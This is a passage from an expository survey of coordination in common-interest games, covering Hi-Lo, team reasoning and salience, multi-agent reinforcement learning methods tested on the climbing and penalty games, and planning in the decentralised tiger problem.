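worse equilibrium: (l − m₁)(l − m₂)

All four factors are positive because the equilibria are strict. Since h is greater than l, each factor in the first line is larger than the one below it, so the better equilibrium is risk dominant. In Hi-Lo the products are 100 and 1.

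Gold and Colman class the Stag Hunt and Hi-Lo together as common-interest games because each has one outcome that is best for everybody. The Stag Hunt is not a common-payoff game, though, since a player who hunts stag alone gets 0 while the other gets 8. If both hunters cared only about their average payoff, the four outcomes would be worth 9, 4, 4 and 7 to each of them. Stag would then be risk dominant, and hunting it would be worthwhile if the partner's chance of doing so were above 3/8, compared with 7/8 under the original payoffs.

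In a common-payoff game with three players, the best equilibrium can be riskier than a worse one. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each decide separately whether to help carry a piano. Everyone gets 10 if all three help, 9 if two do, −10 if only one does and 5 if nobody does. "All help" and "nobody helps" are both strict equilibria. One player switching alone lowers everyone's payoff by 1 in the first and by 15 in the second. If Ann thinks it equally likely that both others will help and that neither will, she expects 0 from helping and 7 from staying out.

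The proof fails here because leaving one equilibrium results in two carriers and leaving the other results in one, and these outcomes have very different payoffs. A third action can have the same effect in a two-player game. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents who learn independently, with some noise in their choices, tend to settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium instead of the payoff-dominant one.

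### Reasoning by levels

Level-k and cognitive hierarchy theories offer another answer to the Hi-Lo puzzle. They start from a level-0 player, who ignores the partner and chooses at random or by some simple habit. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. Against a random partner in Hi-Lo, High yields 5 on average and Low 0.5, so level 1 chooses High. Every higher level then expects High and chooses it too.

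This account avoids the circle because each chain of reasoning ends. It also doesn't require the players to have common knowledge of anything. Gold and Colman report that level 1 is the most common level in experiments, followed by level 2.

They object that the theory does not show High to be rational. A level-1 player assumes the partner is equally likely to choose High or Low, but the partner is another person thinking about the same game. If the argument for High were a good one, the partner would follow it too and would certainly choose High, which contradicts that assumption.

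One defence of the theory is that the mistake does no harm in Hi-Lo as long as level-0 players choose High with probability above 1/11, because High is then still the best response. This defence fails when players try to name the same flower. If level-0 players name flowers at random, every flower is an equally good response, and level-1 players have no reason to say "rose". The theory has to assume that level-0 players favour some answers, and researchers worry that level-0 behaviour may vary from one game to the next.

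### Team reasoning

Bacharach and the economist Robert Sugden proposed that people in such games ask a different question. A player in standard game theory asks "What should I do, given what I expect the other to do?" A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" and proceeds in three steps:

1. Rank the joint actions by how good they are for the team.
2. Check that exactly one is best.
3. Do your own part in it.

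In Hi-Lo, High-High is the single best joint action, so Ann chooses High. Because she does not start by predicting Ben's choice, she avoids the circular reasoning in which each player's choice depends on predicting the other's.

Caring about Ben's payoff does not have the same effect. Suppose Ann maximises a weighted average of her own payoff and Ben's. The two payoffs are equal in every cell of Hi-Lo, so the average equals her own payoff whatever the weights, and the game is unchanged. Gold and Colman conclude that changing what the players value is not enough, and that they have to change who they take the decision-maker to be. Duijf, in *Cooperation, Fairness and Team Reasoning*, reports that most theorists of team reasoning agree, and calls their view the incompatibility claim.

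Ann may doubt that Ben thinks this way. Bacharach introduced a probability, ω, that a player identifies with the group and reasons as a member of it. Suppose Ben will choose Low if he doesn't reason as a group member. If team reasoners choose High, Ann's expected payoff is 10ω, and if they choose Low, she gets 1 for certain. High is better if ω is above 1/10, so in Bacharach's account team reasoning can be worthwhile even when the partner might not join in.

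In Sugden's stricter theory, players reason as a team only if they have reason to believe that the others will too, and only if each player gets more than they could guarantee alone. In his later work, a convention that meets this standard can count as a team solution even if a better one is available. In Hi-Lo, Ann can guarantee herself an average of 10/11 by choosing High with probability 1/11. Low-Low gives each player 1, which is slightly more, so it qualifies. The later theory therefore no longer explains why people choose High rather than Low.

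A critic can object that team reasoning leaves the problem unsolved, because it does not show that Ann ought to think as a member of a team. Bacharach took group identification to be a psychological process that games like Hi-Lo tend to trigger. Sugden regarded it as a choice, but not one that rationality requires. Susan Hurley wanted a theory of rational choice to settle which unit should act. Gold and Colman doubt that such a theory is possible, since judging one unit better already relies on some unit's goals, and they suspect that the best argument for joining a team will be a moral one. They reply to the critic that standard game theory also assumes whose goals count, namely the individual's. If the team is the agent, choosing High follows from the ordinary principle of picking the best means to an end.

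Payoff dominance, level-k reasoning and Bacharach's theory all predict High in Hi-Lo, so players' near-unanimous choice of High is not evidence for one theory over the others. Gold and Colman cite some experiments that support team reasoning and others that support its rivals.

### From better payoffs to better labels

Team reasoning tells Ann what to do only if one joint action is best. If she and Ben have to name the same flower, rose-rose and daisy-daisy are equally good. Roses stand out, but that alone does not give her a reason to say "rose". The philosopher Margaret Gilbert argued that Ann has such a reason only if she expects Ben to say it. Ben's reason depends in the same way on what he expects Ann to say, so the reasoning is circular. Geurts replies that Gilbert's standard of rationality is too strict, because people reason within limits and it is rational for them to take one another's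 limits into account.

David Gauthier, also a philosopher, had tried in 1975 to turn the problem of labels into something like Hi-Lo. Two people want to meet at one of two London stations, St Pancras or Marylebone. St Pancras stands out because one of them is coming from Leicester, which has more trains to St Pancras. A meeting is worth 5 to each. Gauthier gave the players two options: seek the salient station, or ignore salience and choose at random. If both seek it they get 5, and otherwise they get 2.5 on average, so seeking it is the unique best plan. Gilbert pointed out that both could instead seek the station that does not stand out, which is also worth 5 and restores the tie.

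In Crawford and Haller's model, players who have matched repeat their choices. Janssen describes a similar objection to this. With two options, the players could guarantee another match just as well by both switching. With three options, only repeating guarantees a match, because players who both switch could choose different options.

Bacharach's solution also depends on some descriptions fitting fewer things than others. Ann and Ben each choose one of ten wooden blocks and win a prize if they choose the same one. Two blocks are yellow and eight are red. One of the red blocks has a wavy grain, which a player may not notice. Two players who both choose yellow match half the time, since nothing distinguishes the two yellow blocks. If Ann has noticed the grain, let v be the probability that Ben has noticed it too. Choosing the wavy block then succeeds with probability v, because a player who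 sees only colours picks a yellow one. So players who notice the grain should choose the wavy block if v is above 1/2 and a yellow one if it is below.

This makes precise Schelling's remark that matching takes both imagination and logic. A good clue has to be rare enough to single out one option and obvious enough for the partner to notice. The theory also explains why people fail to match. Ann may choose the wavy block when Ben has not seen the grain, or they may both see it but disagree about how likely the other is to have seen it.

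Janssen objects that almost any choice fits the theory if researchers infer v, the likelihood that people notice each feature, from the choices themselves. Michele Bernasconi and Bacharach therefore estimated v from earlier experiments.

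## Learning when mistakes are costly: the climbing and penalty games

People who play Hi-Lo know the payoffs in advance, and if they fail to match they only miss out on a prize. Agents that learn by trial and error have to discover the payoffs, and a mismatch can bring a large loss. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) studied how such agents behave in two small games that researchers still use as tests.

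In the climbing game, Ann and Ben each choose a, b or c:

| | Ben plays a | Ben plays b | Ben plays c | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.3 |
| **Ann plays b** | −30 | 7 | 0 | −7.7 |
| **Ann plays c** | 0 | 6 | 5 | 3.7 |

The best joint action is (a, a), but neither agent knows this at first, so both begin by trying actions at random. The last column shows Ann's average payoff from each action during this phase, which is highest for c and nearly lowest for a. Ben's averages are −6.3 for a, −5.7 for b and 1.7 for c, so he also leans towards c.

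The penalty game is the left-or-right problem with a safe option and a fine, k, for a mismatch:

| | Ben plays a | Ben plays b | Ben plays c | Ann's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays a** | 10 | 0 | k | (10 + k)/3 |
| **Ann plays b** | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| **Ann plays c** | k | 0 | 10 | (10 + k)/3 |

The penalty k is zero or negative. Against a partner who acts at random, the safe action b has a higher average payoff than a or c once k is below −8. At k = −100, a and c each average −30.

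Researchers call this effect relative overgeneralisation. Wei and Luke (2016) define it in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* as agents preferring a worse equilibrium to the best one because their actions in the worse one do better when paired with arbitrary actions by the others. They add that it needs at least three actions per agent, which fits the earlier proof that the better of two strict equilibria in a two-by-two common-payoff game is also risk dominant. Garrido-Merchán traces the effect to the spread of the payoffs. In a similar game, the payoffs of the best action range over 30 units and those of the safe action over only 4, so averaging over an unpredictable partner lowers the value of the best action far more.

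### Independent and joint-action learners

Claus and Boutilier compared two kinds of learner. An independent learner keeps one estimate for each of its own actions. After taking action x and receiving payoff r, it corrects that entry:

Q(x) ← Q(x) + α · [ r − Q(x) ]

This is Q-learning without the next-state term, because the game has only one state. Ann can use it without seeing what Ben does or knowing that he exists.

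A joint-action learner keeps an estimate Q(x, y) for every joint action, so it has to see the other agent's choices. Ann also estimates the probability P(y) that Ben will take each action y, using counts as in fictitious play. She can then work out what each of her own actions is worth:

EV(x) = Σ Q(x, y) · P(y), summed over Ben's actions y

Both kinds of learner need a way to try out actions while favouring good ones. Claus and Boutilier used Boltzmann exploration, which chooses action x with probability proportional to e^(EV(x)/T), or e^(Q(x)/T) for an independent learner. The temperature T falls as play goes on, so the agent chooses almost at random early on and later nearly always takes the action it rates best.

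The first test for both types of learner was the left-or-right problem, with a payoff of 10 for a match. If independent learners kept choosing at random, each learner's estimates for left and right would both settle at 5, giving it no reason to prefer either. With Boltzmann exploration, small early differences grow until the pair favours one side. The independent learners coordinated quickly, and reached each equilibrium in about half of 100 trials.

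Joint-action learners did only slightly better, even though they had much more information. The reason is clearest in the climbing game. Ann, a joint-action learner, may know exactly that (a, a) has a payoff of 11. But she averages the payoffs into one number per action, which discards that detail. While Ben's choices look random to her, she gets EV(a) = −6.3 and EV(c) = 3.7, the same averages that an independent learner would reach.

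### From 5 to 6 to 7

In the climbing game, both agents start by favouring c and collect 5. Ben could get 6 by moving to b while Ann stays on c, but he may not notice this for some time. Suppose Ann plays c with probability 1 − ε and divides the rest equally between a and b. Ben's expected payoffs are

b: 6(1 − ε) + (7 − 30) · ε/2 = 6 − 17.5ε
c: 5(1 − ε) = 5 − 5ε

so b is better only when ε is below 0.08. Ben will not move until Ann explores in fewer than 8 per cent of rounds. Once he has moved, Ann can get 7 by joining him on b. The same calculation shows that this is worthwhile for her only when Ben explores in fewer than about 5 per cent of rounds. The temperature has to fall far enough for each step, and the payoff climbs from 5 to 6 to 7.

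The agents stop at (b, b) because it is an equilibrium. If either agent moves to a alone, both get −30. Ann would prefer a only if Ben played it in more than 77 per cent of rounds and b in the rest, and his own threshold is 73 per cent. By this stage both explore too rarely to come near those figures. If they ever reached (a, a), though, neither would leave it even if the other strayed in a third of all rounds.

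Past play slows the climb, especially for joint-action learners. After Ben moves to b, Ann prefers b to c only if she thinks he will play b with probability above 5/6. If she has seen him play c 100 times, he has to play b more than 500 times before she follows. Claus and Boutilier found in early experiments that basing beliefs only on recent rounds helps.

They also give a convergence theorem that covers both kinds of learner. It requires that

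- the learning rate falls over time, but not too fast (the rates add up to infinity and their squares do not);
- each agent tries each of its actions infinitely often, and never gives any action a probability of zero;
- the probability of taking an action other than the one that looks best tends to zero.

Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing an equilibrium in fixed actions approaches 1. The argument for this is partly informal. The agents leave an equilibrium only if one or more of them make many exploratory moves close together, which becomes rarer as exploration declines. If the agents are not in equilibrium, at least one of them has a better reply and will eventually discover it.

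The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. They could end at a payoff of 7 or 11 in the climbing game, and 2 or 10 in the penalty game. With k = −100, Claus and Boutilier expected the agents to settle on the safe action almost every time, and the chance of reaching 10 rose as k approached zero. The theorem also sets no limit on how long convergence takes. Each move to a higher payoff requires some exploration, and the theorem assumes that exploration decreases toward zero.

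### Optimism about the partner

Since a joint-action learner knows which joint actions are good, it could aim for them instead of averaging over a partner who may still be experimenting. Claus and Boutilier tested three ways of doing so. Each gives a score to the agent's own actions, and Boltzmann exploration then uses that score in place of EV(x):

- The optimistic rule uses MaxQ(x), the highest value of Q(x, y) over all of the partner's actions y.
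- The weighted optimistic rule multiplies MaxQ(x) by the probability, according to the agent's beliefs, that the partner will choose the matching action.
- The combined rule uses ρ · MaxQ(x) + (1 − ρ) · EV(x), with ρ set to 0.5 in the experiment.

They compared these rules with ordinary Boltzmann exploration in the penalty game with k = −10. Ordinary exploration sometimes reached an equilibrium worth 10 and sometimes the one worth 2. The optimistic rule did badly because a and c both look as if they are worth 10, and the rule doesn't help the agents pick the same one. If both agents choose between a and c at random, they average 0, which is less than the safe 2. The weighted rule led to an optimal equilibrium every time, since an agent that has seen its partner play a more often than c tends to choose a. The combined rule was equally reliable and lost less reward during learning.

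These were preliminary results from one game, and Claus and Boutilier drew few formal conclusions from them. All three rules also need the values of joint actions, which independent learners don't have, and the two thought little could be done for such learners. Two years later, other researchers found a method that works for independent learners as long as the payoffs are not random.

### Keeping only the best result

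Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, proposed that each agent assume its partners will learn to play well. A bad payoff then reflects a partner's experiment, and the agent can ignore it. The method is called distributed Q-learning. Estimates start at the lowest possible reward and can only rise:

Q(s, x) ← max { Q(s, x), r + γ · max Q(s′, x′) }

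In the climbing game, Ann's estimates for a, b and c end at 11, 7 and 6, and Ben's end at 11, 7 and 5. Both choose a, and neither needs to see the other's choices.

In the penalty game, the estimates for a and c both reach 10, so the agents need another rule to keep one from choosing a while the other chooses c. Each agent changes its chosen action only when another action has a strictly higher estimate. If the pair plays (a, a) before (c, c), both agents' estimates for a rise to 10 in the same round and both adopt a. If they later discover that (c, c) also yields 10, neither switches, because c's estimate only ties a's.

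Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, report a proof that distributed Q-learning finds optimal policies in any cooperative game, with one state or many, if rewards and transitions are deterministic. Garrido-Merchán's claim that neither this method nor its successors rest on a convergence theorem therefore seems too harsh on distributed Q-learning.

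Without that condition, optimism can fail badly. Kapetanakis and Kudenko (2002), in *Reinforcement Learning of Coordination in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, studied the same kind of learner, and later researchers have adopted their noisy versions of the climbing game. In the partly noisy version, (b, b) gives 14 or 0 with equal probability, so its average is still 7. An agent that remembers only the best result soon records 14 for b, since the chance of playing (b, b) ten times without seeing a 14 is about one in a thousand. From then on b looks better than a, whose record is 11, however many zeros follow. Ann sees only her own action and the payoff, so she can't tell whether a zero means that Ben strayed or that the pair was unlucky. Optimism relies on the assumption that bad results always come from somebody's experiment, which is false when payoffs are noisy.

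### Counting how often the best result occurs

Kapetanakis and Kudenko left the estimates as plain averages and changed how agents choose. Their frequency maximum Q-value heuristic, or FMQ, gives each action the score

Q(x) + w · F(x) · R(x)

where R(x) is the highest payoff the agent has received from x, F(x) is the fraction of the time that x has produced it, and w is a weight. With w = 10 and a random partner, Ann's scores for a, b and c in the climbing game are 30.3, 15.7 and 23.7, so she now prefers a. Any weight above 6 would be enough for this. Kapetanakis and Kudenko reported that agents using the heuristic almost always converged to the optimal joint action, even when mismatches were very costly.

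The frequency also helps with some kinds of noise. In the partly noisy game, a pair that settles on a gets 11 every time, so a scores 11 + 10 × 11 = 121. A pair that settles on b gets 14 only half the time, so b scores 7 + 10 × ½ × 14 = 77. But in the fully noisy game, where every payoff is noisy, (a, a) pays 10 or 12 with equal probability, so its highest payoff also arrives only half the time. Its score falls to 11 + 10 × ½ × 12 = 71, below b's 77.

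### Learning faster from good news

Matignon and two colleagues proposed a compromise in 2007 between averaging and keeping the maximum. Their hysteretic Q-learning has two learning rates. Let d be the difference between the new estimate, r + γ · max Q(s′, x′), and the old one:

Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + α · d if d is positive or zero
Q(s, x) ← Q(s, x) + β · d if d is negative

with β smaller than α. Equal rates give ordinary Q-learning, and if β is zero the estimates never fall.

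With α = 0.1, β = 0.01 and a random partner, Ann's estimate for a in the climbing game rises after an 11 and falls after a 0 or a −30. It settles at the value v where these changes balance, so 0.1 · (11 − v) = 0.01 · (v + v + 30), which gives about 6.7. Her estimates for b and c settle at 3.3 and 5.4, so a has the highest estimate. This holds as long as β is less than one seventh of α, and Ben's estimates also favour a under this condition.

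Noise can still mislead these learners. In the partly noisy game, a pair that settles on (b, b) would value it at about 12.7, though it averages 7, and would have no reason to switch to the outcome that pays 11. But while Ben is still choosing at random, Ann values b at only 5.3 and a at 6.7, so a pair can avoid this mistake if it settles on a first. Hysteretic learners also have to be more optimistic the more the other agents explore, so a designer has to set β and the exploration schedule together.

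### Becoming less forgiving with time

Lenient learning begins with optimism and gradually moves towards averaging payoffs. Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, argue that most low payoffs early in learning result from partners' bad guesses, so agents should ignore them. Later, partners have mostly settled down, and agents can learn about the game from low payoffs.

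Leniency comes from coevolutionary algorithms, as does the term relative overgeneralisation. In these algorithms, each agent has a population of candidate actions, tests them with candidates from its partner's population, and keeps variants of those that do well. In one experiment, the payoffs formed a broad hill peaking at 950 and a narrow hill peaking at 1,050. Agents that tried each candidate with one partner action reached 960 on average, while those that tried it with ten and kept the best result reached 1,042. Starting with ten and switching to two after five generations gave 1,047 for the same total number of trials, so leniency was more useful at the beginning than at the end.

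Wei and Luke give the version of lenient learning for reinforcement learners that researchers now usually compare with other methods. Each action has its own temperature T(x), which starts at 50 and falls by half a per cent every time the agent chooses x. If a payoff is at least as high as the current estimate, the agent always learns from it. If it is lower, the agent learns from it with probability

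1 − e^(−1 / (θ · T(x)))

where θ sets how long leniency lasts. With θ = 1, the agent takes notice of only 2 per cent of low payoffs at the start. The figure is 39 per cent after about 640 choices of the action, when its temperature reaches 2, and over 99 per cent after about 1,100.

Panait and colleagues plot a run that shows how this overcomes noise. In the fully noisy climbing game, both agents at first believed that action b was worth 14. They chose it often, so its temperature fell and they began to count its low payoffs too. Their estimate dropped towards 7, and they tried other actions. They had chosen action a less often, so they were still lenient about its penalties, and they settled on the optimum, (a, a). Over ten sets of 1,000 runs, about 93.5 per cent finished there. FMQ reached the optimum in only about 40 per cent of runs, even after the same team searched extensively for good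 settings.

Lenient learners do not lower initial estimates that are too high, and Wei and Luke found that success in the climbing game fell quickly once the initial estimate rose above 10. They also found that a pair can reach (a, a) and then lose it, because one agent's exploratory move lowers the other's estimate. To prevent this, they have each agent stop exploring when its average temperature falls below 2. The best value of θ was ten million for the climbing game without noise, which in practice means never learning from a low payoff, and 10 for the fully noisy game. Choosing θ therefore requires some prior knowledge of the noise.

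### Changing the game that the agents respond to

Wang and Sandholm's optimal adaptive learning is for agents that can see one another's actions. Each agent estimates the value of every joint action and then constructs a virtual game, in which joint actions whose estimates are within ε of the highest have a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0. In the climbing game, once the estimates are good enough, only (a, a) has a reward of 1. The −30 penalty that could deter Ann from choosing a is now 0, and b and c always give her 0, so she chooses a if she thinks there is any chance that Ben will.

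The margin allows for noise in the payoff estimates. In the penalty game, (a, a) and (c, c) are both worth 10, but Ann might estimate them at 10.1 and 9.8. Without a margin, she would treat only (a, a) as optimal, while Ben, with his own noisy payoffs, might keep only (c, c). The margin must shrink to zero, or the agents would accept joint actions slightly worse than the best. But it must shrink more slowly than the estimation errors, so that eventually it never excludes an optimal joint action.

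When several joint actions have a payoff of 1, the agents still have to settle on one. Each draws a random sample from a record of recent rounds and plays a best response to it, usually breaking ties at random. Since Ann and Ben draw different samples, they are less likely to swap sides in step, as agents using fictitious play can. If the sample contains a round of optimal play and the others' actions throughout the sample fit one optimal joint action, the agent instead repeats its own action from the most recent optimal round. Without this rule, a pair could drift away from a good joint action whenever an agent had two equally good replies.

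Wang and Sandholm's guarantee of reaching an optimal equilibrium holds in any game with a shared expected reward, including games with many states. The proof assumes that the agents see the state and every joint action, keep trying all joint actions in every state, and explore less and less often. It does not cover how much reward the agents lose while learning, which was Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's objection, and the paper contains no experiments. On average, agents exploring at random in the climbing game receive −30 in two rounds out of nine and lose about 3.4 per round.

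Joint-action tables are also large. Seven agents with six actions each need 279,936 joint-action values per state, while independent learners need 42 in total. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (2021) removes the need to see others' actions. It proves convergence, in a probabilistic sense, to a team-optimal policy for agents that know only the shared state and their own costs and actions.

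### Five obstacles and how the methods compare

Matignon and colleagues wanted to explain why a method for independent learners works in one game and fails in another. They identified five obstacles:

- Pareto-selection arises when there are several optimal equilibria and the agents cannot mix parts of different ones, as in the penalty game.
- Non-stationarity means that the value of an agent's actions changes because its partners are learning too.
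- Stochasticity is chance in the payoffs or transitions, which an agent can mistake for a change in its partners' behaviour.
- Alter-exploration is the disturbance that one agent's experiments cause in the others' learning. If each agent explores with probability ε, at least one of n agents explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.1 this is 19 per cent with two agents and 65 per cent with ten.
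- A shadowed equilibrium is one that an agent can leave alone only at the risk of a very low payoff, lower than anything it risks by leaving some other joint action. In the climbing game, (c, c) shadows both (a, a) and (b, b).

They then tested five methods, using the best settings they could find for each. One was WoLF-PHC, the general algorithm that Chalkiadakis and Boutilier had used for comparison in the opt-in problem. Another was their own recursive version of FMQ, which scores an action between its average and its best payoff, and closer to the best payoff the more often that payoff occurs. Wei and Luke later ran a similar comparison. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended on the optimal joint action in the climbing game, with Matignon and colleagues' figure first and Wei and Luke's second. A dash means the group reported no result.

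| Method | No noise | Partly noisy | Fully noisy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 16 / 17 | – / 18 | – / 18 |
| WoLF-PHC | 0 / 4 | – / 4 | – / 7 |
| Distributed Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 7 / 28 | – / 39 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 100 / 100 | 82 / 75 | 0 / 26 |
| FMQ | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 39 |
| Recursive FMQ | 100 / – | 100 / – | 58 / – |
| Lenient learning | – / 100 | – / 99 | – / 90 |

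The two groups' results agree closely on the game without noise, where any form of optimism is enough. They differ more on the noisy versions, probably because the settings differed, but distributed and hysteretic Q-learning fall furthest in both. Lenient learning has the best record in the fully noisy game. Its own designers made that comparison, though they also tuned the rival methods for each game. An extension of recursive FMQ to games with many states came close, with 87 per cent.

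Ordinary Q-learning can do surprisingly well in the penalty game, but its success depends on the cooling schedule. With k = −100, where Claus and Boutilier expected almost certain failure, it reached an optimal joint action in 97 per cent of Matignon and colleagues' runs. They started at a temperature of 5,000 and multiplied it by a fixed factor after every round. The success rate was 0 per cent with a factor of 0.9, 62 per cent with 0.99, 97 per cent with 0.997 and 73 per cent with 0.998. The learning rate in the successful runs was 0.9, so each estimate was close to the latest payoff rather than an average, which may be why a few lucky matches could outweigh the penalties.

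Larger teams made noise much harder to deal with. In a penalty game for five agents, all the methods succeeded in at least 91 per cent of runs when payoffs were fixed. When the safe payoff varied at random, recursive FMQ still succeeded in 94 per cent, but hysteretic learning dropped to 56, ordinary Q-learning to 10 and distributed Q-learning to 0. However, recursive FMQ works only for games with a single state. None of the methods that can handle several states was reliable in a version of the opt-in problem with a penalty of −100 and a noisy safe payoff. Hysteretic learning did best, with 39 per cent.

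The ranking changed in more complicated tasks. In one, two predators had to catch a prey on a grid without colliding. Hysteretic learning and WoLF-PHC made about 40 captures per 1,000 steps, compared with about 25 for distributed Q-learning, even though WoLF-PHC had failed completely in the climbing game. Another task used 270 small actuators to move an object across a surface. Ordinary Q-learning learned to move it in about 20 steps, compared with a minimum of three if there were no chance errors. Matignon and colleagues point out that at most 16 actuators affected the object at any moment. Teams may therefore be easier to train than their size suggests if only a few members interact at a time.

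### Deep-learning versions

All of these methods store their estimates in tables, which doesn't work when there are too many states to list. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, but relative overgeneralisation still occurs. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2024) illustrate it in *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with a game in which two agents each choose among three actions. They get 3 if both choose A, −6 if only one does, and 0 otherwise. An agent does better by choosing A only if its partner chooses A with probability above 2/5. A partner choosing at random does so with probability 1/3, so both agents learn to avoid A.

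Their method, MaxMax Q-learning, extends the idea behind distributed Q-learning to large state spaces. An agent may not see what its partners did, but their actions affect which state comes next. Each agent therefore trains networks to predict the range of states that could follow its own action. It samples several states from that range and learns from the best one, using the target

max over sampled s′ of [ R(s, s′) + γ · max Q(s′, x′) ]

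The outer maximum assumes that the partners will cooperate, and the inner one assumes that the agent itself will act well afterwards. The method often matched or outperformed established alternatives in cooperative tasks. Zhu and colleagues developed it for deterministic environments, where different next states result from different choices by the partners. If chance also affects the next state, the outer maximum will favour actions that happened to have lucky outcomes, as the maximum did in the partly noisy climbing game.

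Other work changes the data that agents learn from. When agents each adjust their own policies directly, using batches of recent play, a batch may contain some joint actions much more or less often than the policies would produce them in the long run. If Ann and Ben choose at random in the climbing game, there is a 35 per cent chance that nine rounds will not include (a, a). *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies* (2025) proposes a central sampler that reduces this error during training, while the agents still learn separately. Its tests, which include the climbing and penalty games, measure whether more runs converge to the optimum. The sampler would not remove relative overgeneralisation, because the averages against a random partner are −6.3 and 3.7 even in a perfectly representative batch.

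*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also uses both games, alongside a task in which two agents must pick up food at the same moment. *QSIM* (2026) uses the climbing game to test whether deep learners can escape a local optimum, but it mainly addresses overestimation. A learner that takes the maximum of many uncertain estimates tends to select ones that are too high by chance. This problem affects both the optimistic methods above and value decomposition, which writes a team's value as a combination of one value per agent. An agent that relies too heavily on maxima may overvalue almost any action, but if it averages too much it will undervalue action a.

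## Planning with private information: the two-agent tiger problem

Ann and Ben had to discover the payoffs in the climbing game, but in the decentralised tiger problem, or Dec-Tiger, they know all the rules and can plan together beforehand. Once they start, each hears things that the other does not. Nair, Tambe and colleagues, in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), adapted the problem from a puzzle for one agent. Researchers still use it to test planners for Dec-POMDPs, in which each agent acts on its own observations.

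Ann and Ben stand in a corridor with two doors. A tiger is behind one and a treasure behind the other, with equal probability. At each step, each of them listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, each hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85, independently of the other. They cannot see each other's actions or the reward, which depends on what they do together:

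| What the pair does | Shared reward |
|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 9 |
| Both listen | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | −101 |

Whenever either agent opens a door, the tiger moves behind a random door, and the sounds at that step are noise. Oliehoek, Spaan and colleagues (2014) point out in *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Decentralized POMDPs* that the agents cannot detect this reset. If Ann opens a door while Ben listens, he goes on counting earlier sounds that no longer indicate where the tiger is.

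### The best plans for two and three steps

Before the agents have heard anything, opening the same door yields −15 on average, and one agent opening a door alone yields −46. If both listen, the reward is −2, so both should listen first.

Suppose Ann then hears the tiger on the left, which makes her 85 per cent sure that the treasure is on the right. If she knew that Ben would open the right-hand door too, she should open it, because the pair would get 0.85 × 20 − 0.15 × 50 = 9.5 on average. Opening together beats listening whenever the agents are more than 69 per cent sure where the treasure is.

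But Ben heard the same sound as Ann with probability only 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. If each opens the door that their own sound favours, they get

0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 100 = −12.2

where the last term comes from opening different doors. If Ben listens and only Ann opens, they get 0.85 × 9 − 0.15 × 101 = −7.5. Opening alone beats listening only if Ann is more than 90 per cent sure. The best plan for two steps is therefore to listen twice, for a total of −4.

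With three steps, each agent can hear two sounds before the last action. Two matching sounds make Ann 97 per cent sure. The best plan is to listen twice, open the door opposite the tiger if both sounds matched, and listen again if they did not. The last step then turns out as follows:

| Third step | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Both open the treasure door | 0.522 | 20 |
| One opens the treasure door, the other listens | 0.368 | 9 |
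| Both listen | 0.065 | −2 |
| They open different doors | 0.033 | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other listens | 0.011 | −101 |
| Both open the tiger's door | 0.001 | −50 |

The average is 9.19, and subtracting 4 for the listening leaves 5.19. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis found the same optimum by exact search in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2008, online copy dated 2011). Nair and colleagues had given −6 as the best value for three steps, which is what the pair gets by listening three times, but 5.19 is achievable under their own reward table.

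With four steps, the optimum falls to 4.80. The agents can achieve it by listening three times and each opening a door only if all three sounds they heard match. If Ann hears two sounds from one side and one from the other, she is only 85 per cent sure where the tiger is, which is not enough to justify opening a door. The extra round of listening lowers the total reward by 2 and raises the expected reward of the last step by only 1.6.

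### Why the agents must choose whole plans

An agent working alone could reduce everything it has heard to one number, the probability that the tiger is on the left. Ann also has to consider what Ben may have heard and what he will do. After hearing one sound from each side, she thinks the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. A lone agent with that belief would expect −2 from listening. Ann expects 3.7, because Ben will probably have heard two matching sounds and will open the treasure door.

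The value of Ann's action therefore depends on Ben's whole plan, including what he would do after sounds he did not hear. His best plan depends on hers in the same way. In an MMDP, agents that know the long-term values can treat each state as a separate small game. Here neither agent knows the state, so a planner has to choose both agents' responses to all their possible histories together.

A plan for T steps specifies an action for each sequence of sounds heard so far. There are 2ᵀ − 1 such sequences, counting the empty one, so each agent has 3^(2ᵀ − 1) plans. The pair has 729 joint plans for two steps, 4.8 million for three, about 2 × 10¹⁴ for four and 4 × 10²⁹ for five. If both agents could see the tiger, the planner would need only one joint action per state, and the agents would open the treasure door and collect 20 at every step.

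### How hard the problem is in general

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2000, online copy dated 2013) that planning for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-complete, even with two agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. A NEXP-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in the class.

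Goldman and Zilberstein note in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents* (2003) that the proof uses a tiling puzzle. Each agent privately learns the position of one square on a large board and names a tile for it. The pair loses if the answers clash, for instance if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that may not lie side by side for adjacent squares. Neither agent knows which square the other has, so they are sure to win only if they agreed beforehand on a legal tiling of the whole board. A few bits can specify a position on an enormous board, so a short problem statement can require an enormous plan.

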